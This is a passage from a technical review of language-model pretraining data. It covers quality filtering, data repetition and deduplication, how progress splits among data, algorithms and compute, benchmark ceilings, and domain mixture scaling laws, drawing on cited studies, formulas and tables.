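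Mizrahi and colleagues then ran their models on the 39 other tests. Among 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, those trained on text matched to the ten standard tests scored 44.2, the same as those trained on the unfiltered pool, while those trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 46.3. On Nemotron-CC, the matched text still beat no filtering (48.5 against 45.0), but DCLM-Baseline scored higher, at 50.4. The 4.7 multiplier is therefore specific to the ten standard tests. The 3.1 in the middle row is a better estimate of general usefulness, because the researchers chose that text without using the tests that produced the number.

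A classifier's good examples are also an unreliable guide to what it selects. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier gives document *x* the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{crawl}}(x)}$$

where the two probabilities are how likely the document is to occur in the reference set of good examples and in the crawl. A high score therefore goes to documents that are unusual for the crawl, even if they aren't typical of the reference set. In their experiments with 350-million-parameter models, stricter filtering usually raised scores on ARC-Easy. But with most reference sets, strict filtering eventually made the models worse at predicting the reference text, and in some cases worse than a model trained on the whole crawl.

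They conclude that these filters work mainly by removing bad pages. In one test, they used a filter to build a large reference set from the crawl, then filtered the crawl again using that set as examples of good text. Training on the second selection gave 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for training on the reference set directly. The second selection was also much stricter (the top 1% of documents rather than the top 20%), which could account for some of the difference. Classifiers also learn irrelevant features of their reference sets. One of theirs favoured short documents because its reference set happened to contain short ones.

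### How much of the pool to keep

Because benchmark-targeted ranking gives every document a score, Mizrahi and colleagues could vary how much text they kept. Small budgets did best with the top 3% of tokens, and larger budgets with more. For the RefinedWeb pool, they fitted the best share to keep, in percent, as

$$F_{\text{opt}}(C) = 0.006 \times C^{0.14}$$

At 10²⁰ FLOP, $C^{0.14}$ is 10^2.8, or about 631, so the best share is 3.8%. At 10²³ FLOP it is 10^3.22, or about 1,660, which gives 10%. Each tenfold increase in compute raises the share by a factor of 1.38. On Nemotron-CC the fit was $4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$, which rises much faster:

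| Compute (FLOP) | RefinedWeb pool | Nemotron-CC pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 3.8% | 4% |
| 10²³ | 10% | 22% |
| 10²⁵ | 19% | 71% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 33% | over 100% |

The last two rows extend the rules far beyond the models that produced them. Taken literally, the Nemotron-CC rule reaches 100%, which means keeping all the data, at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the RefinedWeb rule reaches it at about 10³⁰. The share kept can't exceed 100%, so the Nemotron-CC rule has to flatten before it passes that level. One plausible reason for the gap between the rules is that Nemotron-CC was deduplicated more thoroughly and included some rewritten pages, so there was less rubbish left to remove.

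Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same trend with ordinary quality classifiers and found none distinguishable from noise. They suspect that the disagreement comes from Mizrahi's reliance on extrapolation. That objection is fair for the shift towards keeping 30% of the text, which happens at budgets above those used to fit the laws. The two results may still be compatible. Nait Saada's team trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens, or about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Between their smallest and largest budgets, the RefinedWeb rule predicts that the share of text to keep rises from roughly 2.5% to 5%, a change that noisy benchmarks could easily hide. So the evidence for lighter filtering at larger budgets comes mostly from one team, and the exact shares are unreliable.

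Model size also seems to affect the best share of data to keep more than training length does. When Mizrahi and colleagues kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters and added tokens, the best share grew slowly, and their fit for that case gives about 15% at 35 trillion tokens. A developer who over-trains a small model should therefore filter more strictly than one who spends the same compute on a larger model.

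### When the whole crawl beats its best parts

If the best share keeps growing, it reaches 100% at some budget. Mohri and colleagues tested whether this happens even for the raw crawl, spam included. Training on 240 trillion tokens until the model stops improving is far beyond any budget, so they drew a random pool of 670 million tokens. They applied the five filters in the first table and trained models on each version with much more compute than that little text would normally justify. Across all their experiments, the models ranged from 15 million to 7 billion parameters. For each size, they tuned the number of training steps and the weight decay.

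They scored the models by average loss on three other collections: ordinary cleaned web pages, educational pages and synthetic textbook-style writing. All three are cleaner than the crawl, so the test text doesn't favour the unfiltered pool.

At low compute, the raw pool was the worst of the six training sets. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the raw pool than on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models reached that point earlier. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the raw pool had the best loss, 3.37. For the 15-million-parameter model, there was no sign that the raw pool would ever beat the four looser filters.

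This reversal would not show up in experiments at ordinary compute budgets. Li and colleagues found that the scores of ten curation methods on 400-million-parameter models correlated at 0.84 with their scores on 7-billion-parameter models, and took this as evidence that researchers can use small tests to pick the best dataset for larger runs. But they scaled text and model size together, whereas Mohri's team held the text fixed and kept adding compute.

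The strict filters left almost no text to train on. DCLM-Baseline kept only about 14 million tokens of the pool, a tiny amount for a model with a billion parameters. To test whether this was why it lost, Mohri and colleagues gave it 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had, and it still lost to the raw pool. Scarcity is still central to the result, because although the filtered text is better per token, a large model eventually learns all it can from it, while the discarded pages still contain something new.

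### Why bad text stops hurting

Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk text to the pool to find out how bad text could get before it did harm. The first was strings of invented words, each made of three to eight random letters. The second was real web pages from outside the pool with their words shuffled.

Both kinds of junk hurt the smallest models. As the models grew, the damage from random strings shrank, and the shuffled pages became useful. At 330 million parameters, every mixture of shuffled and real text beat the clean pool after about 11 billion training tokens, except the one with eight times as much shuffled text as real text. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a shuffled page still shows which words occur together, so a model can learn from it that "France" is related to "Paris". The one clear drawback was worse prediction of a document's first token, where the model has no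 earlier text to judge whether the page is shuffled.

In a related result from ordinary training, Nait Saada and colleagues found that models trained on mostly intact pages often predicted heavily scrambled text better than models trained on that scrambled text. This advantage can exist only because training is imperfect, since with perfect optimisation, training on the scrambled text would give the best predictions of it. In their fitted laws, the advantage held for fewer combinations of clean and scrambled text as the number of training tokens grew, which fits the pattern of junk mattering less in longer runs.

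Mohri and colleagues explain the role of model size with a simple mathematical model. Suppose the data mixes several prediction tasks, such as continuing articles and continuing spam, whose inputs don't overlap. The network is a single linear map of rank *r*, so it can represent at most *r* independent patterns. Its lowest possible error is

$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

where ρ is the number of patterns in the data and $\sigma_j^2$ is the error from missing the *j*-th largest. Say there are three patterns of size 4, 3 and 1, and the second comes from spam. A rank-2 model learns the two largest and misses the useful pattern of size 1, so removing the spam would help it. A rank-3 model learns all three, and a filter gains it nothing. This model is linear and assumes unlimited data, so it shows why capacity matters but not how much training a real network needs.

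Capacity can't rescue a model from text that is wrong. If enough pages gave Copenhagen as the capital of France, a large model would learn that too. Mohri and colleagues describe the benefit of filtering in this case, as a reduction in loss, by

$$-\log\left(p + (1-p)\,r\right)$$

where *p* is the share of relevant text that gives the right answer, and *r* is now the fraction of wrong text the filter keeps divided by the fraction of right text it keeps. Filtering helps only if *r* is below 1. For questions on medical genetics, they used a language model to sort matching pages from the crawl, and found on average 2.80 that supported the right answer and 0.23 that contradicted it. If all those pages count equally, *p* is about 0.92, and even a filter that removed every wrong page would lower the loss by only 0.08. A filter that was twice as likely to keep wrong pages as right ones would raise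 it by about the same amount. They checked only a few academic subjects, so subjects that attract more misinformation could look different.

### How far away the crossing point is

To estimate when the raw crawl would outperform filtered data at full scale, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with pools of up to 10 billion tokens, this time only against RefinedWeb. A 1-billion-parameter model needed more passes over larger pools before the raw text gave better results: about one pass over 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion.

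They then extrapolated to 240 trillion tokens in two ways. One assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, close to the ratio for the active parameters of DeepSeek's largest V4 model, and the other assumes four passes over the crawl. Both put the crossing near 10³⁰ FLOP. The rule *C* ≈ 6*ND* shows what those runs would look like:

| Assumption | Parameters | Tokens processed | Passes over the crawl |
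|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens per parameter | 17 trillion | 10,000 trillion | 42 |
| Four passes | 174 trillion | 960 trillion | 4 |

Mohri and colleagues put the largest current pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on xAI's figures for Grok 4, a model from 2025. The crossing point, about 10³⁰ FLOP, is 2,000 times higher, and about 100,000 times the compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They also cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, a tenth of the crossing point. If compute continued to quadruple every year from the Grok 4 level, it would reach the crossing point after about five and a half years.

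The projection goes far beyond its evidence. The largest pool tested was only 15 times the size of the smallest, but the full crawl is 24,000 times larger than that largest pool. Each fit has at most five points, one per model size, and some of those rest on crossings that the researchers extrapolated rather than observed, so even a near-perfect straight line is weak evidence.

The required compute rises roughly with the square of the pool size between the 2-billion-token pool and the full crawl. An error in that slope is less worrying, since a true exponent 0.1 higher or lower beyond the largest pool would change the answer by less than a factor of three. A bigger danger is that the relationship stops being a straight line. For an 80-million-parameter model, the crossing disappeared at 10 billion tokens because the loss started rising again after too many passes. Larger models might have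 the same problem on much larger pools. The full crawl also contains a higher proportion of duplicates than a small sample, so 240 trillion tokens overstates how much distinct text it has.

The result also covers only one filter at full scale. A looser filter that removed only spam could keep outperforming the raw crawl at compute budgets where RefinedWeb no longer does. Developers can also give good documents more weight without discarding the rest, an approach Mohri and colleagues didn't test. So 10³⁰ is best read as a rough estimate of the compute at which RefinedWeb's rules would stop improving on the raw crawl.

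### A small good set, repeated

Well below that budget, a developer who runs short of filtered text must either repeat it or loosen the filter. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline, the top tenth of RefinedWeb's documents, with one pass over RefinedWeb itself. Repeating DCLM-Baseline gave better results at every budget they tested, provided that they increased the weight decay.

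At their largest scale, models had 12.6 billion parameters and processed 252 billion tokens, about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP. The more often DCLM-Baseline had to repeat, the lower the score, here the same 22-test average as before:

| Passes | Distinct tokens | Usual weight decay | Doubled weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 53.2 | 53.9 |
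| 10 | 25 billion | 48.9 | 52.3 |

Using a tenth of the text lowered results by less than three points with doubled weight decay, and by more than six with the usual setting. Fang and colleagues found that the strict set can be repeated fewer times when the model is large relative to the number of training tokens. They also expect a looser filter to win when text is much scarcer than compute, as in Mohri and colleagues' experiments. In Mohri's test with 1 billion parameters and a 10-billion-token pool, the raw text won only after about 100 billion training tokens. Training for that long on the RefinedWeb portion would have taken 77 passes. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, since strictly filtered text wins when it is repeated around ten times but loses when it is repeated many dozens of times.

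Repeating the whole set equally is also wasteful, because some documents deserve more repeats than others. Fang and colleagues found that pages with many copies on the web tend to be better than average, although training on the extra copies mostly hurts. In one test they cut DCLM-Baseline down to 138 billion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model. A random sample, which favours widely copied pages, scored 42.2% on MMLU. Removing all duplicates before sampling, so that every page had an equal chance, scored 28.5%. Keeping the copies themselves scored lowest, at 25.1%, which is no better than guessing.

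They therefore chose the number of copies of each document themselves. When there was plenty of text, taking one copy of each top-scoring document worked best, and the resulting model scored 46.0% on MMLU. When the candidate pool was only twice the size of the training run and full of duplicates, it worked best to include up to five copies of the highest-scoring documents and fewer of weaker ones. This scored 41.2 on the 22-test average, compared with 34.1 for leaving the duplicates as they were.

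### What filtering is worth at present budgets

The largest of these controlled comparisons used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/160 of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Up to that scale, filtering seems at first to matter less as compute grows. Mizrahi and colleagues found that DCLM-Baseline beat the unfiltered RefinedWeb pool by 5.0 points when 7-billion-parameter models were trained on 140 billion tokens, but by only 1.5 points at 1.4 trillion tokens.

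But each additional point takes more compute as scores rise. Ten times as many tokens raised the unfiltered score by 7.3 points. At that rate, the 5.0-point lead is equivalent to 4.8 times the compute and the 1.5-point lead to 1.6 times. If improvement slows during training, the first figure is too high and the second too low. A constant multiplier of 2.6, the average from their scaling laws, fits both results, so there's no firm evidence yet that the gain from this filter is shrinking.

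The supply of good text is a more immediate limit. Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline would provide 38 trillion tokens, enough for the largest published runs. But Fang and colleagues found that 83% of documents were near-duplicates in a version of the dataset built from a very large crawl. If the same share of tokens is duplicated in the full dataset, only about 650 billion are distinct. A 33-trillion-token run would go through those about 50 times, far more than the ten passes Fang's team tested. A developer at this scale needs a looser filter, more sources or newer crawls, and should repeat only the best documents.

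Even a looser cut discards most of the text. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the RefinedWeb rule gives a cut that keeps 19% of a 24-trillion-token pool, or about 4.6 trillion tokens, which is less than 2% of the raw crawl. For general English benchmarks, a good classifier probably still cuts the compute needed by a factor of two to three compared with text that has only been through the cleaning rules. For school science the factor may be ten or more, and for some practical or factual tasks there may be no gain.

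## How much of past progress came from data, algorithms and compute

Filtering is only one of many changes since 2019. Developers also collect more text, design and train their networks differently, and use far more compute. To estimate how much each change contributed to progress, some researchers have trained models with old and new data or algorithms and compared them. Others have fitted statistical models to the published results of existing systems.

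### Seven recipes crossed with seven corpora

The most direct test of data against algorithms is the Dwarkesh Podcast's September 2026 experiment, which produced the 12.0x multiplier for corpora and the 3.7x multiplier for model recipes. A recipe includes the network's design and starting values, the optimiser and the learning rate. The team chose one published recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the wider web.

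The team trained a model from scratch for each of the 49 combinations of seven recipes and seven corpora, using 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per model. To see how scores rise with compute, they also trained models at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with at least three runs per point. At each budget, they varied the model size to find the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same corpus. They used the same tokeniser and batch size for every model and evaluated each one on OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy tests.

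The team calculated each multiplier by finding the smallest budget at which the newer version matched the older version's score at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 2025 corpus needed about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a twelfth as much, and the 2025 recipe needed about 2.7 × 10¹⁸. Over six years, that is a gain of 1.51x a year from data and 1.24x from recipes.

### Whether the two gains are independent

If the compute savings were independent, using the newest corpus and the newest recipe together would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. The team measured the joint gain directly as 1.57x a year, which compounds to only about 15x. Their error range for the yearly figure, 1.49 to 1.65, compounds to between 11x and 20x, so measurement noise is unlikely to explain the gap.

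Yet they conclude that the gains from recipes and corpora are mostly independent. They modeled each of the 49 scores as a fixed number of points for the recipe plus a fixed number for the corpus. This explained 88% of the variance (R² = 0.88), and the other 12% reflects noise and recipes that suit particular corpora.

The two results can both be right, because the sum measures points at a fixed budget, while a multiplier measures the compute needed to reach a fixed score. Suppose a new recipe adds 2 points at every budget on either corpus. If a tenfold increase in compute raises scores on the old corpus by 3.5 points, those 2 points are worth a factor of 10^(2/3.5), or 3.7, in compute. If it raises scores on the new corpus by 10 points, they are worth only 10^(2/10), or 1.6. The joint gain is then 12 × 1.6, or about 19, even though the points add exactly.

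These slopes are invented. Scores would have to climb about six times as fast on the new corpus as on the old one to bring the joint gain down to 15. That seems like a lot, so there is probably some real interaction too. An R² of 0.88 is compatible with that, since it averages over all 49 combinations, while the joint gain compares only the newest pair with the oldest. The fit also has 13 adjustable numbers, which would explain about a quarter of the variance even if the scores were pure noise. The team trained each combination only once, so they can't separate interaction from noise.

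Because the gains overlap, the credit for each depends on which change comes first. Assuming that each separate gain was measured with the other ingredient at its 2019 version, switching to the new corpus first gives a factor of 12, and the new recipe then gives a further factor of only 1.25. If the recipe changes first, it gives a factor of 3.7, and the corpus then gives a further factor of about 4. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over the possible orders. This gives data a factor of 7.0 and recipes 2.1, so data gets 72% of the joint gain on a logarithmic scale. A funding proposal on Manifund recommends this calculation for a similar experiment at several scales. The evidence supports the claim that data contributed more than recipes in this experiment, but not the claim that their compute savings multiply.

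### How far the small scale distorts the result

At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the smallest corpus, has about 9 billion tokens, so a run of this size never uses up any of the corpora. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the text's quality but almost none of the effect of its quantity. A run as long as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would have to go through OpenWebText more than 3,600 times.

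Scale could raise or lower the data multiplier. The team suspect that data quality matters less in large models, partly because developers train frontier models on up to 100 times the compute-optimal number of tokens, and a very strict filter would leave so little data that training would need dozens of passes over it. But they expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at larger scales because it is bigger.

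The 12-fold gain also depends on the choice of tests. They seem to have suited the Pile so badly that the team had to extrapolate to estimate its multiplier. The same tests may overstate the quality of newer corpora, whose makers often choose filters by how well the resulting models score on benchmarks. Some of the gain probably reflects a better match to this style of question.

The 3.7x figure for recipes is also uncertain. The team carefully tuned only the learning rate, and the NeoX recipe scored below GPT-2 at 10¹⁹ FLOP despite a lower loss on a separate text collection. The team also argues that compute savings are the wrong measure of what model research achieved. Much of that research went into keeping large runs from failing and fitting them into memory, which doesn't help at 290 million parameters but makes a frontier run possible.

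### Setting the gains beside the growth of compute

Neither multiplier measures the effect of a bigger compute budget, so "mostly data" in the experiment's title means data rather than algorithms. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: 4x to 6x), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models* reports faster growth before mid-2020, while language models were catching up with the largest systems in other fields.

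| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Better corpora, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 12 | 1.1 |
| Better recipes, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 15 | 1.2 |
| Frontier training compute, at 5x a year | about 15,600 | 4.2 |

The pattern is similar for individual models. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, 1,700 times as much. If the factor of 15 held at the frontier, compute would account for 78% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. That is close to the 80–90% that Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute, although the small-scale multipliers may not hold at budgets tens of millions of times larger.

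The compute figure includes a large increase in training text, as in the analysis by Mertens and colleagues. Under the Chinchilla law, 15,600 times the compute requires about 125 times the tokens.

### Estimates from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, tried to separate these quantities using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. For each model they knew the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the loss on standard test texts, mostly from Wikipedia and news articles. They then added time to the Chinchilla law by replacing *N* and *D* with

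$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y - Y_0)}$$

where *Y* is the model's publication date and $Y_0$ a reference year. A newer model then behaves as if it had more parameters and more text than it really has, and the constants *a* and *b* measure how fast this advantage grows.

They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Between 2014 and 2023 this adds up to a factor of about 22,000, while the compute that developers actually used grew about a million-fold. Compute therefore accounts for a little under two-thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values for pairs of models. For the improvement in predictions between a 2012 network and GPT-3, the split was:

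| Source of the improvement | Share |
|---|---|
| More parameters | 48.6% |
| More tokens | 32.4% |
| More efficient use of parameters | 2.1% |
| More efficient use of data | 16.8% |

On these figures, more text contributed about twice as much as all improvements in data efficiency. But the last row combines two reasons a model may need fewer tokens, that the text is better or that the model learns more from the same text, and Ho and colleagues say their method can't separate the two. One of the team later wrote for Epoch AI that even the split between parameter and data efficiency is weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure can reverse it.

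A more serious problem is that the model treats all developers as equally efficient at any given date. Like the regression by Mertens and colleagues, it can therefore fail to separate the benefit of better text from that of a bigger budget. Parker Whitfill argues that this bias could make the estimate too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI calls this a potentially devastating rebuttal, although other statistical studies have also found severalfold gains per year.

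### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would predict 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlapped, as they did in the experiment with corpora and recipes.

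With estimates from other work for mixtures of experts, tokenisers and better datasets, the total for small models was still under 100. Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the missing gain appears only at larger budgets. In their experiments, loss above the unavoidable minimum fell roughly as $aC^{-\alpha}$ for LSTMs and as $bC^{-\beta}$ for transformers, with β larger than α. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor of

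$$M(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,\beta/\alpha - 1}$$

Because β/α is greater than 1, this multiplier grows with the budget. In the experiments it was 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, it helps to produce a total gain of about 3,360:

| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of total, on a logarithmic scale |
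|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6 | 12% |

The first two changes depend on scale and make up 88% of the total. The second meant training smaller models on more text, so part of the gain credited to algorithms came from adding data.

The total relies on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the budget in the table. Gundlach and colleagues confirmed that the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain even if the measured difference between the exponents is off by 25%. They also concede that better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap, because few researchers have studied how to scale them.

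Gundlach's team found that changes to transformers since 2017 brought modest savings that did not grow with compute. This fits the low multiplier for recipes in the Dwarkesh Podcast grid, since every recipe in the grid is a transformer and the grid begins after the large jump.

Any yearly rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to dense transformers, over which their advantage stays at about 2x. Some of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress would then come from growing compute budgets.

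Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets. They judged from the literature that the gain from data was at most 3x, and left it out of their total of 3,360 because it was so uncertain. Ho's total is 6.5 times larger, and better text might explain part of the difference.

### What better data might explain

Published estimates of yearly progress are far apart, partly because they count different things:

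| Source | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.57x | Public corpora and recipes, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | Algorithms, extrapolated to 2023 budgets |
| Ho and colleagues | about 3x | Pretraining algorithms and data quality |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10x (2x to 50x) | Algorithms and data, including post-training |

Epoch AI's essay on software progress explains why the higher figures are hard to attribute to algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10x a year would make the later model about a million times more efficient. The two designs differ in some important ways, such as DeepSeek-V3's use of mixture-of-experts, but these differences seem unlikely to account for a millionfold gain. The essay gives better data and scale-dependent algorithms as the two plausible explanations and suggests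 that both played an important part.

According to the essay, capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is evidence for the role of data. Algorithms that help more at larger budgets can't explain those gains, but better text, synthetic data and new reinforcement learning tasks could. The Dwarkesh Podcast grid lacks these kinds of data, since its corpora are mostly different selections from the same web crawl, so it might understate what frontier developers gain from data. For now, this is an inference by elimination, because outsiders can't test private corpora.

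The answer matters for forecasts of what happens if AI systems take over AI research. If most gains need larger training runs, a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress too. Data may be easier to improve without more chips. The Dwarkesh Podcast team credit the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with observing that many past improvements to corpora look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error. That is plausible for the filters in the grid, but the best filter for a small model may not be best for a large one.

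### A ceiling set by pretraining compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer can expect to reach with a given pretraining budget. They collected results for about 5,000 post-trained models on six benchmarks and evaluated more than 2,000 others themselves. For each benchmark they estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed:

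$$q(C) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1 + e^{-(a + b\log_{10} C)}}$$

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from a floor of $y_0$ and levels off at $y_0 + L$. When fitting it, they penalised a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below, which pushes the curve towards the top of the data. They did not use the single best score because of outliers. For example, one model with a billion parameters, whose name includes "Benchmaxx", scored 83% on the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%.

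At 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the estimated ceilings are:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 54% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions | 42% |

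Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the ceilings move over time. They divided the existing models into four periods, fitted the curve to one period and compared it with the next period's models. For BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of newer models below the old ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. For mathematics, and to a lesser extent IFEval, more newer models than intended exceeded the old ceiling. When the team added models released up to March 2026, mathematics was again the main exception, with the gains mostly at high compute.

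This evidence favours compute. If better data and training methods had let models achieve much more with the same compute, newer models should have beaten the old ceiling on all six benchmarks. On four of them, the reliable way to score higher was to use more pretraining compute.

The test is less demanding than it sounds, though. The first period runs to June 2024 and the others last three months each. At the Dwarkesh Podcast's rate of 1.57x a year, better data and recipes would have the same effect as only 12% more compute per quarter, which is far too little to notice. The models from after March 2025 add another year, but a year at that rate would shift the curve by only a fifth of an order of magnitude. The result is hard to reconcile with progress of 10x a year on these four benchmarks, but it doesn't rule out steady progress in data.

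The study can't separate compute from text either, for the same reasons that the regression by Mertens and colleagues can't. The thousands of models also share a small number of pretraining runs. In the original leaderboard data, only 26 base models had at least ten descendants in any one period, and more than 600 of the entries came from Llama 3 8B alone. The models therefore vary widely in post-training but cover only a few dozen pretraining corpora. Zhang and colleagues say they don't claim compute is the only driver, and they describe the ceiling as specific to current data curation and post-training.

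Using a ceiling also hides differences in data. The ceiling depends mostly on the best models at each budget, which presumably used good text. A developer with a poor corpus could produce models far below the ceiling without changing it much.

For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52% between the earliest and latest dates in the data. Much of this rise could come from over-training. On MATH Level 5, the ceiling rose from 3% to 94%. Small models have almost caught up with large ones in mathematics but remain clearly behind on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge.

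Zhang and colleagues also found that three underlying factors explained about 95% of the variation between models on the six benchmarks. Only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute, while the ceilings on the other two were almost flat. More compute therefore seems to raise a model's general level without determining its particular strengths.

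## How domain mixture weights decide what a model becomes good at

If compute mainly sets a model's general level, its particular strengths must come from something else, most obviously the mixture of text it trained on. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They measured each checkpoint's loss on general text, such as web pages, and on the correct answers to benchmark questions, to check whether models with the same loss on general text also do equally well on the benchmarks.

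### Equal loss, unequal skill

Models trained on different corpora did not. These are the losses of three models with 417 million parameters and the same Llama design, each after about 8 billion tokens:

| Training corpus | General text | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.58 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 3.96 | 4.04 |
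| C4 (an older cleaned web crawl) | 3.58 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 3.76 | 4.78 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 3.41 | 5.96 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.18 | 4.68 |

The first two models predict general text equally well, but the FineWeb-Edu model is far better on MMLU and slightly worse on HellaSwag and PIQA. MMLU alone accounts for 83% of the gap between their averages, so the advantage of FineWeb-Edu here is mostly an advantage at exam questions. The Pile model has the lowest loss on general text and still does worse on the tests than the FineWeb-Edu model. (Its general score is flattering, because the Pile is one of the five collections that make up the general text.)

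For any one corpus, the two losses follow a curve called a shifted power law:

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

$L_x$ is the loss on general text and $L_y$ the loss on a test. $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that a model trained on this corpus could reach on each, even with unlimited parameters and training. *K* and κ set the steepness and bend of the curve.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *K* and κ are 1 and $E_x$ is 2.5 for two corpora, but $E_y$ is 2 for the first and 3 for the second. At a general loss of 3.5, a model trained on the first corpus has a test loss of 3, and one trained on the second has a test loss of 4. More compute lowers each model's losses along its own curve, but the second model could only reach a test loss of 3 at a general loss of 2.5, which would take infinite compute.

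Kaplan's team found that loss on other kinds of text falls in step with loss on the training corpus. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how far the curve relating these two losses moved when they changed one part of the training setup. Changing the corpus opened an area of 0.22 between the old and new curves, while changing the tokeniser, architecture, optimiser settings, model size or context length opened an area of at most 0.02. Even the curve for Mamba, which works quite differently from a transformer, stayed close to the transformer's when both trained on the same text. These results suggest that the corpus determines how the two losses are related.

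The evidence is weaker for skills than for losses. One Mamba model never beat guessing on ARC-Challenge, although its loss followed the curve throughout. The models the team trained were also small, with at most 420 million parameters, though the analysis included some public models with up to 20 billion.

### Putting the weights into a scaling law

Developers can change a corpus without finding new text by changing the share of training tokens they draw from each domain. Many set these mixture weights by hand, trying a few mixtures and keeping the best, or use each domain in proportion to its size. A more systematic method, used in RegMix (2024), is to train many small proxy models on different mixtures and fit a regression that predicts loss from the weights. Because the regression is fitted to small models, developers have to assume that the best mixture for them is also the best for a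 larger model.

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, instead added the weights to the Chinchilla law:

$$L = L_{\text{Chinchilla}}(N, D) + \frac{1}{C_1 h_1^{\gamma_1} + C_2 h_2^{\gamma_2} + \dots + C_k h_k^{\gamma_k}}$$

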